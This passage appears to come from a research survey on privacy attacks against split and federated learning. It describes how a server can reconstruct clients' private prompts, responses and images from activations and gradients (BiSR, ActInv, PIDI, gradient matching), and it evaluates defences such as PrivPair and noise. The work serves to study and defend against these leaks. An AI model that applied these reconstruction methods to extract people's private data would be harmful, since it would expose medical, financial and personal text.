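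Split language models therefore usually have a U-shaped arrangement, in which the client keeps the first and last layers. With LLaMA2-7B, which has 32 blocks, the client might hold the first two and the last two, and the server the other 28. This suits a law firm that lacks the hardware for the whole model, and a vendor that doesn't want to hand the model over. But the server still receives data computed from the text, namely the activations from the client's first layers and, during training, the gradient from its last layers.

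### Why a public base model helps the attacker

In the passive attacks on split image models, the client's layers had started from random weights, so the server had to build a substitute for them. Language-model clients usually fine-tune a model that someone else has trained. The server can download the original weights, or already has them if it belongs to the vendor.

Fine-tuning changes the client's layers, but apparently not by much. In *Unveiling the Vulnerability of Private Fine-Tuning in Split-Based Frameworks*, Qin, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that the original weights stayed close enough to the fine-tuned ones to be useful to an attacker. They call this the "not-too-far" property and suggest, from a comparison with image models, that it may be specific to language models. However, their main tests trained only LoRA adapters, for at most 600 steps, so the layers had little chance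 to change much.

### Guessing the text, then refining the guess

BiSR, the attack that Qin and colleagues built on this property, assumes an honest-but-curious server with some auxiliary text. The server:

1. runs the auxiliary text through the public copy of the client's first layers, and trains a small network, the inverter, to turn the activations back into tokens;
2. applies the inverter to the client's activations to get a first guess;
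3. refines the guess using the gradient from the client's last layers;
4. refines it again using the activations from the client's first layers.

Step 3 is a form of gradient matching. Let $b$ be the activations the server returned to the client, $G$ the gradient the client sent back, and $\bar{h}$ the public copy of the last layers. The server looks for the labels that would have produced that gradient:

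$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_{y'} \left\| \frac{\partial\, \ell(\bar{h}(b),\, y')}{\partial b} - G \right\| .$$

Since the labels are the text, this directly improves the guess. Gradient matching on federated updates can recover the right words in the wrong order. The server avoids that problem here because it already has $b$, which lists the positions in order.

In step 4, the server converts the guess into token embeddings $e'$ and adjusts them until the public copy of the first layers, $\bar{f}$, turns them into something close to the observed activations $a$:

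$$\hat{e} = \arg\min_{e'} \; 1 - \cos\!\big(\bar{f}(e'),\, a\big) .$$

It then replaces each embedding with the nearest real token. A good first guess matters in both steps, because a search that starts far from the answer can settle on a wrong one.

Qin and colleagues attacked GPT2-large, LLaMA2-chat-7B and ChatGLM3-6B while the models trained on everyday-reasoning questions, maths problems, Wikipedia articles or code. The auxiliary text was usually news articles with names and dates replaced, so it differed from most of the targets.

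Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning*, later ran BiSR against four newer models with 3 to 14 billion weights. The private texts were bank customers' requests, queries to other services and mental-health conversations. With no defence, the attack's ROUGE-1 scores ranged from 0.95 to 1.00 out of 1. These tests favoured the attacker, who had 512 auxiliary examples from the same dataset as the client's texts and knew the client's current weights.

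### Attacks on a model in use

A split model produces no gradients once training is over, but the activations can be enough to recover the text. *What Does the Server See?* (Fan and Wang, May 2026) presents ActInv, an attack that uses only BiSR's activation matching. It starts from randomly chosen embeddings and takes 2,000 steps. It needs no inverter or auxiliary text, but it assumes that the server knows the client's layers exactly. In the tests, the client ran the first five blocks and the server ran the rest, including the layers that produce the answer, so only the prompt was private.

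Fan and Wang tested six Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 30 billion weights, and four Falcon3 models, with 1 to 10 billion. The prompts were general questions from AlpacaEval and patients' messages to doctors from iCliniq. ActInv recovered more than 98% of the tokens from every Qwen3 model and 92% to 99% from the Falcon3 models. Recovering a full prompt from Qwen3-8B took about seven minutes on one graphics card.

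They link this success to other researchers' proof that different texts almost always produce different activations in a language model. The proof explains why the activations contain enough information to identify the text, but it doesn't guarantee that ActInv will find the text, because the search passes through embeddings that don't correspond to any token.

Random noise protected prompts only when it also ruined the answers. With Qwen3-0.6B and general questions, noise with a variance of 0.1 left 95% of the reconstructed tokens correct. A variance of 1 reduced this to 4%, but the model's answers no longer made sense. Setting the smallest 70% of activations to zero reduced the share of correct tokens from nearly 100% to 70% in the same test, though Fan and Wang describe the effect as modest. Splitting the model at a later block also helped somewhat. With half the activations set to zero,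 the share fell from 99.8% when the client ran two blocks to 78% when it ran seven.

### Recovering the response as well as the prompt

In the U-shaped arrangement, the client's last layers produce the response, so the server does not receive it directly. But a language model generates one token at a time and takes each new token as input for the next, so the activations the client sends cover the response as well as the prompt.

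Gu, Ye and Liu used this in an attack called PIDI (*From Prompts to Responses*, June 2026). The server makes separate initial guesses at the prompt and the response. For the prompt, it uses BiSR's inverter, trained on only 50 auxiliary examples. For the response, it runs the output of its own middle layers through the public copy of the client's last layers and reads off the predicted tokens.

It then refines both guesses by activation matching, 50 positions at a time. This is possible because these models process text from left to right, so the activations for the first 50 tokens don't depend on later tokens. The server can choose those tokens, hold them fixed and move on to the next 50. A final search adjusts the whole text at once.

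Gu and colleagues tested the attacks on Llama3.2-3B, Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using financial, medical and general questions. They scored the recovered text with BLEU, which measures matching runs of words on a scale from 0 to 1, and averaged the scores for prompts and responses. PIDI scored between 0.80 and 0.99. BiSR without its gradient step scored between 0.32 and 0.85, and became less accurate as texts got longer.

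Activation matching without a first guess scored 0.31 at best, which is hard to reconcile with ActInv's near-perfect results. Three differences may explain the gap. Gu and colleagues' server had only the public version of layers the client had since fine-tuned, their search also had to cover the response, and it measured ordinary distance instead of the cosine. Their experiments don't separate the effects of these differences. If the fine-tuning is the main cause, keeping it private gives some protection against ActInv, but little against an attacker who can train an inverter on 50 examples.

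### What the gradients add

The activations alone reveal a great deal about the text. In October 2026, Politis and Pappas measured how much the gradients add by comparing two attackers who differed only in whether they saw the gradients (*What Gradients Add to Text Leakage in Split Language Models*, 2026).

The client ran the first three or six of GPT-2's twelve layers, and the server ran the rest. The server would need the labels, so it would already have the text. The attacker is therefore someone who watches the traffic at the cut, without the labels or the server's layers, but with a copy of the client's layers and 32 public passages. The attacker uses those passages to learn a linear map from activations to token embeddings, which gives a shortlist of 32 candidates for each position. A search then builds the text from left to right, keeping the candidates whose activations best match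 those observed at the cut.

The gradient at each position carries information about the next token. An attacker who sees the gradients uses them to choose half of the shortlist, and so tries the same number of candidates as an attacker who doesn't see them. Politis and Pappas repeated the attack on ten trained models, using 256 Wikipedia passages of 32 tokens each.

| Layers on the client | Attacker's copy of them | Tokens, without gradients | Tokens, with gradients | Whole passages, without | Whole passages, with |
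|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Public | 97.4% | 98.3% | 43.1% | 55.5% |
| 3 | Client's own | 97.8% | 98.7% | 51.4% | 66.1% |
| 6 | Public | 94.2% | 97.4% | 13.7% | 37.8% |
| 6 | Client's own | 94.8% | 98.3% | 20.2% | 58.6% |

In the third row, the gradients raise token accuracy by only three percentage points but nearly triple the number of passages recovered without a mistake. These are two measures of the same improvement. If errors were independent, an attacker who got 94.2% of tokens right would recover all 32 tokens in about 15% of passages ($0.942^{32} \approx 0.15$), and one who got 97.4% right would do so in about 43%.

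When Politis and Pappas gave the attacker gradients from a different passage, the gain disappeared, so it came from the information in the gradients. First-token errors affect the count of whole passages recovered. The gradients can't help with the first token, because no earlier position predicts it, and more than half of the remaining errors were in first tokens. About a third of the wrong first tokens differed from the right one only by a leading space, which a reader wouldn't notice.

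The choice of measure matters even more when judging defences. Politis and Pappas tested secret mixup, in which the client blends each activation with a decoy from earlier training data. No attack recovered more than 1.5% of passages exactly, but the attacks still recovered 83% to 91% of tokens, about half to two-thirds of names and at least 94% of numbers. The defence also raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts new text, by 27% to 32%.

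### A defence with two secret adapters

Jin and colleagues argue that noise can't solve the problem, because the attacker and the client both need the model to predict tokens accurately. In their federated version of split training, the server regularly receives the client's updated first and last layers so that it can combine them with other clients'. The server can then run the client's activations through its own copy of the rest of the model and read the predicted tokens. Fine-tuning improves those predictions, so the attack gets better as training goes on, and noise strong enough to spoil them also spoils the training.

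Their defence, PrivPair, published in September 2026, gives the client two small secret networks, $h_1$ and $h_2$. The client changes its activations $a$ before sending them, and corrects what the server returns, $b'$:

$$a' = a + h_1(a), \qquad \hat{b} = b' + h_2(b',\, a' - a) .$$

The aim is to make $\hat{b}$ close to $b$, the activations the server would have returned without the defence. The client trains both networks beforehand on public conversations. It trains $h_2$ to reduce the recovery error, $\mathcal{L}_2$, and $h_1$ to reduce

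$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \mathrm{sim}(b', b) - 2\,D(p', p) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_2 .$$

Here $\mathrm{sim}$ measures the similarity between the two sets of activations, and $D$ measures how much the predictions $p'$ that the server could make from $b'$ differ from the normal predictions $p$. The first network therefore learns to mislead the server in ways that the second can undo. The server's layers stay frozen because they would otherwise adapt to the altered activations and work badly once the client removed the secret networks.

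The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. The attack scores are ROUGE-1, and the last column shows the model's accuracy in classifying bank requests after fine-tuning. Its accuracy before fine-tuning was 54%.

| Defence | BiSR, bank requests | BiSR, mental-health conversations | Accuracy, bank requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 0.99 | 70.9% |
| Noise in the embeddings | 0.96 | 0.99 | 62.4% |
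| Noise in the activations | 0.97 | 0.99 | 52.5% |
| Distance correlation | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0% |
| PrivPair | 0.08 | 0.27 | 66.4% |

Across all four models, BiSR scored at most 0.27 against PrivPair, and three weaker attacks scored 0.05 or less. Training took about 40% longer, mostly because of the preparation.

However, Jin and colleagues trained BiSR's inverter on ordinary activations and, for fairness, used it against every defence without retraining it on the altered ones. PrivPair is designed to move activations away from those the inverter was trained on, while the noise defences keep them fairly close. Qin and colleagues had already found that their inverters recovered far more from noisy activations after training on noise of a similar strength, so they combined several inverters, each trained for a different noise level.

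### How a faulty test can make a defence look good

*LLM-Attack Suite* (Politis and Pappas, 2026) lets a defence pass only if the same kind of attack succeeds on the unprotected model, because an attack that fails even without a defence can't show whether the defence works. PrivPair's evaluation meets this condition, since BiSR scored at least 0.95 with no defence. But an attack that succeeds on ordinary activations may not suit altered ones. *LLM-Attack Suite* also tested defences that compressed GPT-2's activations from 768 numbers per token to between 64 and 256. An attacker who knew the compressor and searched through it still recovered, on average, between 19% and 69% of tokens, depending on the depth of the cut.

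The test text can also change the result. One simple attack on unprotected GPT-2 recovered 63% of tokens from Wikipedia passages and 100% from artificial clinical notes. The notes followed fixed templates, so the 100% result isn't evidence about real patient records.

In November 2026, Politis and Pappas (2026), in *Separating Measurement Failures from Defence Failures in Split Language-Model Privacy*, re-examined their own earlier experiments and found several ways in which a test had gone wrong:

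- **An overlooked message.** A client hid its real activations among decoys, and a test of the activations found no significant leak. But the gradients the client sent back were exactly zero for every decoy, so the server could tell which activations were real. Recovering the words was much harder, and a test attack beat a constant guess by at most 1.5 percentage points.
- **Shifted labels.** A scoring program compared each activation with the next token instead of the current one. With "Please call me tomorrow", an attacker who correctly read "call" from the second activation would have been wrong, because the program expected "me". A low score would then look like privacy.
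- **Untested probes.** A probe is a small model that tries to read one fact from the messages. Before use, it should find a leak in an unprotected model and find nothing in shuffled data. Only four of the 24 probes required for a study of 19 set-ups passed such checks.

The study is still useful despite its faulty probes. The four sound probes found leaks in 13 of the 19 set-ups, and the other six set-ups failed because the model lost too much quality or gained too little from the server's layers. Repairing the faulty probes could only have revealed more leaks, and one working attack is enough to reject a defence. A failed attack is evidence only that the defence resists that particular attack.

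Some researchers instead estimate the mutual information between the text $X$ and the messages $Z$, which measures how much one reveals about the other. A common method trains a network $T$ and uses the inequality

$$\mathbb{E}[T(X, Z)] - \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{T(X, Z')}\big] \le I(X; Z) ,$$

where $Z'$ comes from an unrelated text. The left side is only a lower limit. If $T$ has learned nothing and always outputs zero, the estimate is zero, even if the client is sending its text in plain form.

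Politis and Pappas sort privacy claims into five groups. A claim is a breach if a sound test found a leak, and a non-detection if a sound test found none. It is undetermined if the necessary tests are missing or failed their checks, invalid if an error meant the score measured something else, and out of scope if it concerns an attacker the experiment didn't cover. They chose their examples from one research programme after seeing the results, so the study can't show how common such mistakes are elsewhere.

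By this standard, PrivPair's low scores are a non-detection for a server that doesn't adapt its attack. Protection against a server that does adapt is out of scope. Jin and colleagues argue that the server couldn't retrain the inverter, because it would need examples of known text paired with altered activations, and $h_1$ never leaves the client. But in their federated test, 64 clients shared eight pairs of secret networks, so a client colluding with the server could supply such examples for every client that shares its pair. The server could also use the published training method to train many versions of $h_1$, then train one inverter on all of them. Or it could adapt SDAR, which learned to imitate an image client's layers without seeing inputs matched to their activations. These attacks might fail, since two training runs can produce very different secret networks, but Jin and colleagues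 didn't test any of them.

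## The cases compared: assumptions, shared parts and defences

The table compares the main attacks by what each one needs. The first eight rows cover federated learning and the other seven cover split learning. The last column lists the defences that researchers tried against each attack, including those that failed.

| Attack | Attacker | Sees | May alter | Auxiliary data | Other knowledge or conditions | Target | Defences tested |
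|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | Honest-but-curious server | One client's gradient | Nothing | None | Usually the label; small batches, few local steps | Images | Pruning, sign compression, noise, MixUp, InstaHide |
| Learning to Invert | Honest-but-curious server | One client's gradient, after any defence | Nothing | Images from the same dataset | Which defence the client uses; batches of up to four | Images | Pruning, sign compression, noise |
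| *SPEAR++* and the passive cascade | Honest-but-curious server | One client's gradient | Nothing | None | Fully connected first layer with ReLU | Images, table rows | Noise (*SPEAR++*) |
| ARES | Malicious server | One client's gradient | The model's weights | None | Standard preprocessing | Images | Noise |
| Sentences from the residual | Fellow client | Successive shared models, its own update | Nothing | None | Step size, number of clients | Sentences | Noise, clipping |
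| Sending clients different models | Malicious server | The sum of updates | The model each client gets | None, or images for the canary version | ReLU for the simpler version | One client's update, or whether it holds a given image | Secure aggregation |
| Telling updates apart in a sum | Honest-but-curious server | The sum of updates | Nothing | Data like the clients' | Two candidate updates | Which of the two a client sent | Secure aggregation |
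| Membership inference on a finished model | Partner or other user | Predictions | Nothing | Similar records, or models trained on them | The person's record and outcome | Membership | Differential privacy |
| Feature-space hijacking | Malicious server | Each image's activations | The gradients it returns | Unlabelled images of the same general kind | None | Images, traits | Distance correlation, noise, detection |
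| SDAR | Honest-but-curious server | Each image's activations | Nothing | Labelled images from the same classes | The task; the architecture helps | Images | Distance correlation, dropout, deeper cuts, LightSplit |
| UnSplit | Honest-but-curious server | Each image's activations | Nothing | None | The client's architecture | Images | Distance correlation, LightSplit |
| Norm and direction attacks | Party without labels | Each record's gradient | Nothing | None, or one buyer's gradient per batch | Yes-or-no labels | Labels | Equal noise, Marvell |
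| Model completion | Party without labels | Its own trained layers | Nothing, or its own training steps | A few known labels | Number of classes | Labels | Noise, pruning, rounding, earlier cuts |
| BiSR | Honest-but-curious server | Each text's activations and gradients | Nothing | Some text | The public base model | Text | Noise, distance correlation, PrivPair |
| ActInv | Honest-but-curious server | Each prompt's activations | Nothing | None | The client's exact layers | Prompts | Noise, zeroing activations, later cuts |

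### How much the attacks assume

An attacker can get some of these things far more easily than others. Du, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, ranked the assumptions behind gradient inversion by how readily a real server could meet them:

- Level 0: the gradient, the model, the size of the inputs and the number of examples;
- Level 1: general knowledge, such as the smoothness of photographs;
- Level 2: the distribution of the client's data, which lets the server train an image generator;
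- Level 3: details of local training, such as the batch size and step size;
- Level 4: the private batch's normalisation statistics;
- Level 5: tampering with the model or the protocol.

They consider the first two levels realistic and the next three strong. They reject level 5 as too easy to detect.

This ranking is a useful start, but a higher level doesn't always mean a better or less realistic attack. In Du and colleagues' own tests, level 3 knowledge hardly helped. When a client trained on ten batches of CIFAR-10 images, gradient matching had an LPIPS score of 0.143 with the client's settings and 0.145 without them. Level 4 can be easier to reach than level 3, because an attacker can calculate the statistics from shared running averages after a single step, as Valadi and colleagues showed. Level 5 includes the canary gradient, which a client would struggle to notice.

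The levels also leave out conditions that depend on the client, such as the number of local steps, which matters a great deal. On batches of four CIFAR-10 images, Du and colleagues found that the LPIPS score of images reconstructed by gradient matching rose from 0.019 after one step to 0.252 after eight. They treat images scoring above 0.1 as unrecognisable, but Huang and colleagues could still recognise images in a test where the average score was 0.52. The two sets of scores probably aren't comparable, perhaps because LPIPS depends on the network that computes it.

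The model's first layer matters too. Du and colleagues prove that gradients can't always identify a batch if it contains more numbers than the model has weights. With $B$ inputs of $D$ values each and $p$ weights, some different batch gives exactly the same gradient whenever

$$p < B \times D .$$

A fully connected first layer with 1,000 neurons has 1,000 weights for every input value, so this result does not rule out attacks on batches of up to 1,000, which is consistent with the passive cascade's results. Du and colleagues also wrote that an honest-but-curious server could use algebra to recover only a single image, and only from a shallow network, but *SPEAR* recovered whole batches that same year.

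### Techniques the attacks share

Many of the attacks search for an input that reproduces something the attacker observed. If $s$ is the observed signal and $T$ the calculation that produced it, the attacker looks for

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{x'} \; d\big(T(x'),\, s\big) + \lambda R(x') ,$$

where $d$ measures the mismatch and $R$ penalises implausible inputs. Du and colleagues define optimisation-based attacks on federated learning this way. Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning*, use nearly the same formula for split learning. In gradient matching, $T$ computes a gradient. In UnSplit, ActInv and the last step of BiSR, it runs the client's first layers. A federated server always knows $T$, because it sent out the weights. A split-learning server has to guess the client's layers, as in UnSplit, or obtain a copy.

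When the private values have only a few possible combinations, the attacker can try them all. *Evaluating Privacy Leakage in Split Learning* (2023) describes an attack that compares the returned gradient with the one each combination would produce. For a census record, this took 840 comparisons and 16.8 seconds. A small amount of noise weakened the attack without much effect on training.

Other attackers train an inverter on similar data and apply it to the private signal. Learning to Invert does this with federated gradients, while PCAT, FORA and SDAR do it with image activations. BiSR uses an inverter for its first guess at a text. The federated server can make perfect training pairs by running its own images through the shared model. The split-learning server first needs a substitute for the client's layers, and the quality of that substitute can matter more than the choice of images.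 *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* (2024), which introduced FORA, reports better reconstructions than PCAT in almost every test, although PCAT had some of the private images and FORA had only images from a different distribution.

Hijacking and SDAR use a discriminator to align two sets of activations. Pasquini and colleagues explain that the attacker would ideally match activations image by image, but can't because it doesn't have the client's images. A federated server doesn't need this step because it already has the client's weights. Hitaj and colleagues' federated attack also uses a discriminator, but to generate typical members of a class.

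Recovering one item and subtracting it helps only when the attacker sees several items added together. The cascade recovers and subtracts images and other inputs, while *SOMP* and the residual attack do the same with sentences. A split-learning server receives each record's activations separately, so it has nothing to subtract.

The attacker can also try to isolate one contribution from the start. Trap weights separate images within a batch, as does the layer inserted by Fowl and colleagues. The attacker can also separate one client's update from the rest by sending clients different models or surrounding the target with fake clients. Shi and colleagues describe another method, published by Lam and colleagues in 2021, that compares sums from many rounds.

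Suppose three clients' updates are 5, 7 and 9. Clients 1 and 2 take part in one round, clients 1 and 3 in the next, and clients 2 and 3 in the last. The server sees 12, 14 and 16, and can calculate client 1's update as (12 + 14 − 16) / 2 = 5. With more clients and rounds, it writes the sums as

$$G = P\,U ,$$

where each row of $G$ is one round's sum, each row of $U$ is one client's update, and $P$ contains a 1 wherever a client took part and a 0 elsewhere. Lam and colleagues' server doesn't know $P$. It works out each client's column from the sums and from device statistics that show how often the client took part over certain periods. The equation treats each client's update as the same in every round, so rapid changes during training should make the attack less accurate.

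In both federated and split learning, labels leak through the predicted probability minus the true label. *iDLG* uses the sign of this difference in a federated gradient, and the direction attack uses the same sign in the gradient that a split-learning party receives.

### Federated and split learning compared

In one round of FedAvg, a client that makes five passes over 600 images sends one update. In split learning, it sends 3,000 sets of activations, one for each image in each pass. The server can also link each set to the client that sent it, a link that secure aggregation can hide in federated learning.

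In federated learning, the server and every client have the whole model, but a split learning server usually lacks the client's layers, which makes an attack harder. Pasquini and colleagues dismiss this as security through obscurity, and it offers little protection when a client fine-tunes a public language model. Hybrid systems can combine the risks of both methods. *Towards Privacy-Preserving and Heterogeneity-aware Split Federated Learning via Probabilistic Masking* (2025) points out that an attacker who receives both the clients' updates and their activations can combine them. The original SplitFed design sends the updates and activations to separate servers for this reason.

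Federated and split learning also differ in who controls training. A federated client receives its starting weights from the server but computes the gradient itself, whereas a split-learning client relies on the server for the gradient that trains its own layers. Hijacking attacks exploit this reliance. Split-learning clients also have some influence over the server's layers. Pasquini and colleagues adapted Hitaj and colleagues' generator attack to U-shaped split learning, where the malicious client needed to use the shared model as a discriminator without changing it. A federated client can freeze its own copy, but in U-shaped split learning the server holds the middle layers and updates them at every step.

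The client gets around this by shrinking its gradient. It sends $\epsilon \nabla_{\text{out}}$ instead of the correct gradient $\nabla_{\text{out}}$, with $\epsilon$ set to 0.00001, so the server's layers hardly change. The gradient that comes back is also too small by a factor of $\epsilon$, so the client divides it by $\epsilon$ before using it to train its generator. With ten honest clients, the attack produced typical handwritten digits and faces. A suspicious server might notice the tiny gradients, but examples that the model already classifies well also produce tiny gradients.

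Pasquini and colleagues conclude that split learning "appears worse" than federated learning because it "consistently leaks more information" and makes attacks harder to detect. They didn't test a federated attack alongside their own. Their attacker could alter the gradients, had auxiliary images and observed at least 1,000 batches. Gradient matching, the best-known server attack on federated learning when they wrote, used a single gradient, without altering gradients or using auxiliary images.

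Later attacks by honest-but-curious servers allow a closer comparison. SDAR rebuilt images from large batches about as well as gradient matching rebuilt single images, but its attacker had labelled images from the same dataset. Learning to Invert also used such images, and its squared error for a single image was half of SDAR's error at the earliest cut, although the networks differed. Learning to Invert handled at most four images at a time, so split learning helps an attacker mainly with larger batches.

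Even that advantage disappears for some networks. When the first layer is fully connected, the cascade can recover more than 100 inputs exactly from one gradient sent by a client. Federated learning may also expose more to fellow clients than split learning does. Clients can subtract successive models to recover other people's sentences, while the malicious split-learning client recovered only typical members of a class. Shabbir and colleagues see the exposure of gradients or activations as a weakness of collaborative training in general.

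The claim therefore seems right when the attacker is the server and the model is an ordinary image network, especially if federated clients take many local steps, but "consistently" is too strong. A direct test would train the same network on the same images with federated and split learning, and give the attacker the same auxiliary data in both cases.

SplitGuard, which detected every hijacking run, has since undermined Pasquini and colleagues' claim about detection. The evidence that Wang and Li's federated detector works is much weaker.

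### Which defences cover which attackers

In the next table, "covered" means that the defence limits what the attacker can learn, provided the defence's assumptions hold and any noise is strong enough. "Untested" means that the work discussed in earlier sections contains no test or proof either way. A dash means that the defence doesn't apply.

| Defence | Honest-but-curious federated server | Malicious federated server | Fellow federated client | Honest-but-curious split server | Malicious split server | Party without labels | User of the finished model |
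|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure aggregation | Partly | Not covered | Not covered | – | – | – | Not covered |
| Noise added by the server | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | – | – | – | Covered |
| Noise added by each data holder | Covered | Covered | Covered | Partly | Not covered | Partly | Covered |
| Noise shared among clients, with secure aggregation | Covered | Not covered | Covered | – | – | – | Covered |
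| Homomorphic encryption | Covered if the server lacks the key | Untested | Not covered | Untested | Not covered if gradients stay readable | Not covered | Not covered |
| Trusted hardware | Covered | Covered | Only with noise | Untested | Untested | Untested | Only with noise |
| Detection of tampering | Not covered | Partly | Not covered | Not covered | Covered for hijacking | Untested | – |
| Reduced activations | – | – | – | Partly | Not covered | Partly | Untested |

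Noise added by each data holder protects against the most attackers in federated learning, but it is less dependable in split learning. There, it weakened the exhaustive search over census records, but it protected prompts from ActInv only when it also ruined the model's answers. Randomised labels protect individual buyers but do not hide the general pattern of who buys.

Hayashitani, Mori and Teranishi (2024), in *Survey of Privacy Threats and Countermeasures in Federated Learning*, recommend combining defences in horizontal federated learning. Secure computation hides updates from the server, differential privacy limits what other clients can infer, and encrypted connections protect against eavesdroppers. This combination is suited to an honest-but-curious server. A malicious server could still get around these defences by registering fake clients, unless each real client added enough noise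 to protect itself.

Encryption also has to cover every message that reveals the private data. *Split Without a Leak* (2023) examines a system in which the server receives two gradients from the client's last layer, one for its outputs and one for its weights. If $A$ has one row of input activations for each example and $D$ has one row of output gradients, the weight gradient is

$$W' = A^{\top} D, \qquad \text{so} \qquad A^{\top} = W' D^{-1}$$

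whenever $D$ is square and invertible. The server made it square by telling the client to use batches of five, the same as the number of classes. It then recovered activations that closely resembled the real ones, and parts of them resembled the client's original data. Encrypting the activations alone would not have prevented this.

Defences that reduce activations usually lack a formal guarantee. *Measuring and Controlling Split Layer Privacy Leakage Using Fisher Information* (2022) offers a partial one, a lower limit on the average error of any unbiased attack, meaning one whose reconstructions would average to the true input over many attempts. Attacks that favour plausible images generally don't meet this condition, so their error can fall below the limit. The limit may therefore not hold for SDAR and hijacking, which both use networks trained on real images.

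### How surveys divide the field

Some surveys classify attacks by method. Guo and colleagues separate optimisation-based, analytic and generation-based attacks, and *Gradient Inversion in Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same three groups. Du and colleagues use two, treating generators as a form of optimisation. These groupings explain why one attack fails on a batch that another can solve, but a hospital can't use them to work out whom it has to trust.

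Shi and colleagues start instead with the attacker, who may be an honest-but-curious server, a malicious server or a malicious client. *Trustworthy Distributed AI Systems* (2024) groups attacks by where the gradient leaks. An attacker may take a client's update at the server or on the client's own device, or may capture the gradient of a single example during local training. A single example's gradient gives the attacker much more information than the server normally receives, so a successful attack on it is little evidence that an attack on an ordinary update would succeed.

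Hayashitani and colleagues divide systems by how the parties' data overlap, which reveals a leak missing from the first table. Before a bank and a shop can train on vertical data, they have to match their customers, so the bank learns which of its customers use the shop even if nobody attacks the model. Hayashitani and colleagues rate this risk as high and suggest adding dummy customers whose data don't affect training. The bank would still see the matches but wouldn't know which were real.

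Their scheme also omits label inference as a threat to horizontal learning, although *iDLG* can read a label from the gradient. It lists no use of differential privacy for vertical learning, but randomised labels provide it.

For split learning, Khan and Michalas ask who attacks, what leaks, and when and where this happens. They found that earlier surveys had mostly covered performance and communication. Shabbir and colleagues describe attacks by strategy, constraints and effectiveness, and divide them into data reconstruction, label inference, property inference and model manipulation. They list hijacking among the attacks that evade detection, which is hard to reconcile with SplitGuard's results, particularly since Alptekin Küpçü co-wrote both papers.

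Zhao and colleagues relate attacks and defences to applications and regulation. Their approach is the most useful for choosing a system, because a method that protects one phone user among thousands may not protect one of two hospitals.

### Weak points in how researchers test attacks

In *Federated Learning Attacks Revisited*, Wainakh, Zimmer and colleagues (2022) reviewed 48 papers, published up to 2021, on attacks against federated learning. Of these, 29 dealt with privacy and 19 with poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the model. They found that some attacks needed unusual training settings, such as batches of fewer than eight examples. Others needed many malicious clients or frequent participation by the attacker. Hitaj and colleagues' attacker, for example, took part in more than 50 consecutive rounds. Some attacks worked only if the data were divided in a way that suited the attack.

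They also identified six problems with the tests themselves:

- More than half the papers used MNIST, the handwritten digits, and 15 used only simple or very small images.
- In 37 papers, the researchers divided an existing dataset among imaginary clients instead of using data that came from separate users.
- Of 41 papers that attacked convolutional networks, 21 used simple ones.
- In 27 papers, the researchers simulated at most 100 clients, and another 13 papers gave no number.
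- In 21 papers, the researchers tested no defence.
- For 40 papers, Wainakh and colleagues found no public code.

Every paper had at least one of these weaknesses or unrealistic assumptions. The count is too strict in places, since a hundred clients, though unrealistic for phones, is ample for hospitals. The figure for missing code may also be too high, because it includes Geiping and colleagues' paper, whose code Huang and colleagues had examined in 2021. Wainakh and colleagues stress that they aren't denying the vulnerabilities. A simplified test can still prove that an update leaks data, but it can't show how much a typical client would leak.

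Papers from 2025 and 2026 have fixed some of this. Wainakh and colleagues found that 46 of the 48 papers studied classification. Researchers have since attacked object detectors, reinforcement learning and language models with billions of weights. Ren and Zhang note that researchers now also apply gradient inversion to large batches and to evidence gathered over many rounds. ARES and the cascade handle batches far larger than the earlier norm of fewer than eight.

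Other shortcuts remain, such as the use of small networks: the cascade and ARES results come from networks with only two and four layers. Valadi and colleagues criticise many results for depending on simplified architectures or idealised training. They also chose easy conditions for the attacker, but with good reason, since an attack that fails on one image after one step will probably also fail on a larger batch.

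Tests of defences have become more common, but not always more convincing. For example, Jin and colleagues didn't retrain BiSR's inverter against PrivPair, and Ren and Zhang don't mention any inverter trained against their own defence.

Research on poisoning has similar problems. *Decoding FL Defenses* (2025) covers 50 papers on defences and reports that about 30% of them used only MNIST and 40% used simplistic attacks. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) re-ran poisoning attacks on images, text and tables under more practical conditions. Several attacks that had looked consistently strong lost their effect or visibly damaged the model's normal performance. These results show how much an idealised test can exaggerate an attack's strength, although they don't measure privacy leaks.

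However, realistic tests don't always favour the client. Du and colleagues found that gradient inversion often recovered the outline of a clock but not the time, and concluded that overall similarity overstates the leak. With text, a measure can instead understate the leak. Secret mixup, for example, prevented nearly all perfect recoveries but left most numbers exposed. A test for a hospital or bank would need to count the names, diagnoses and amounts that an attacker gets right.
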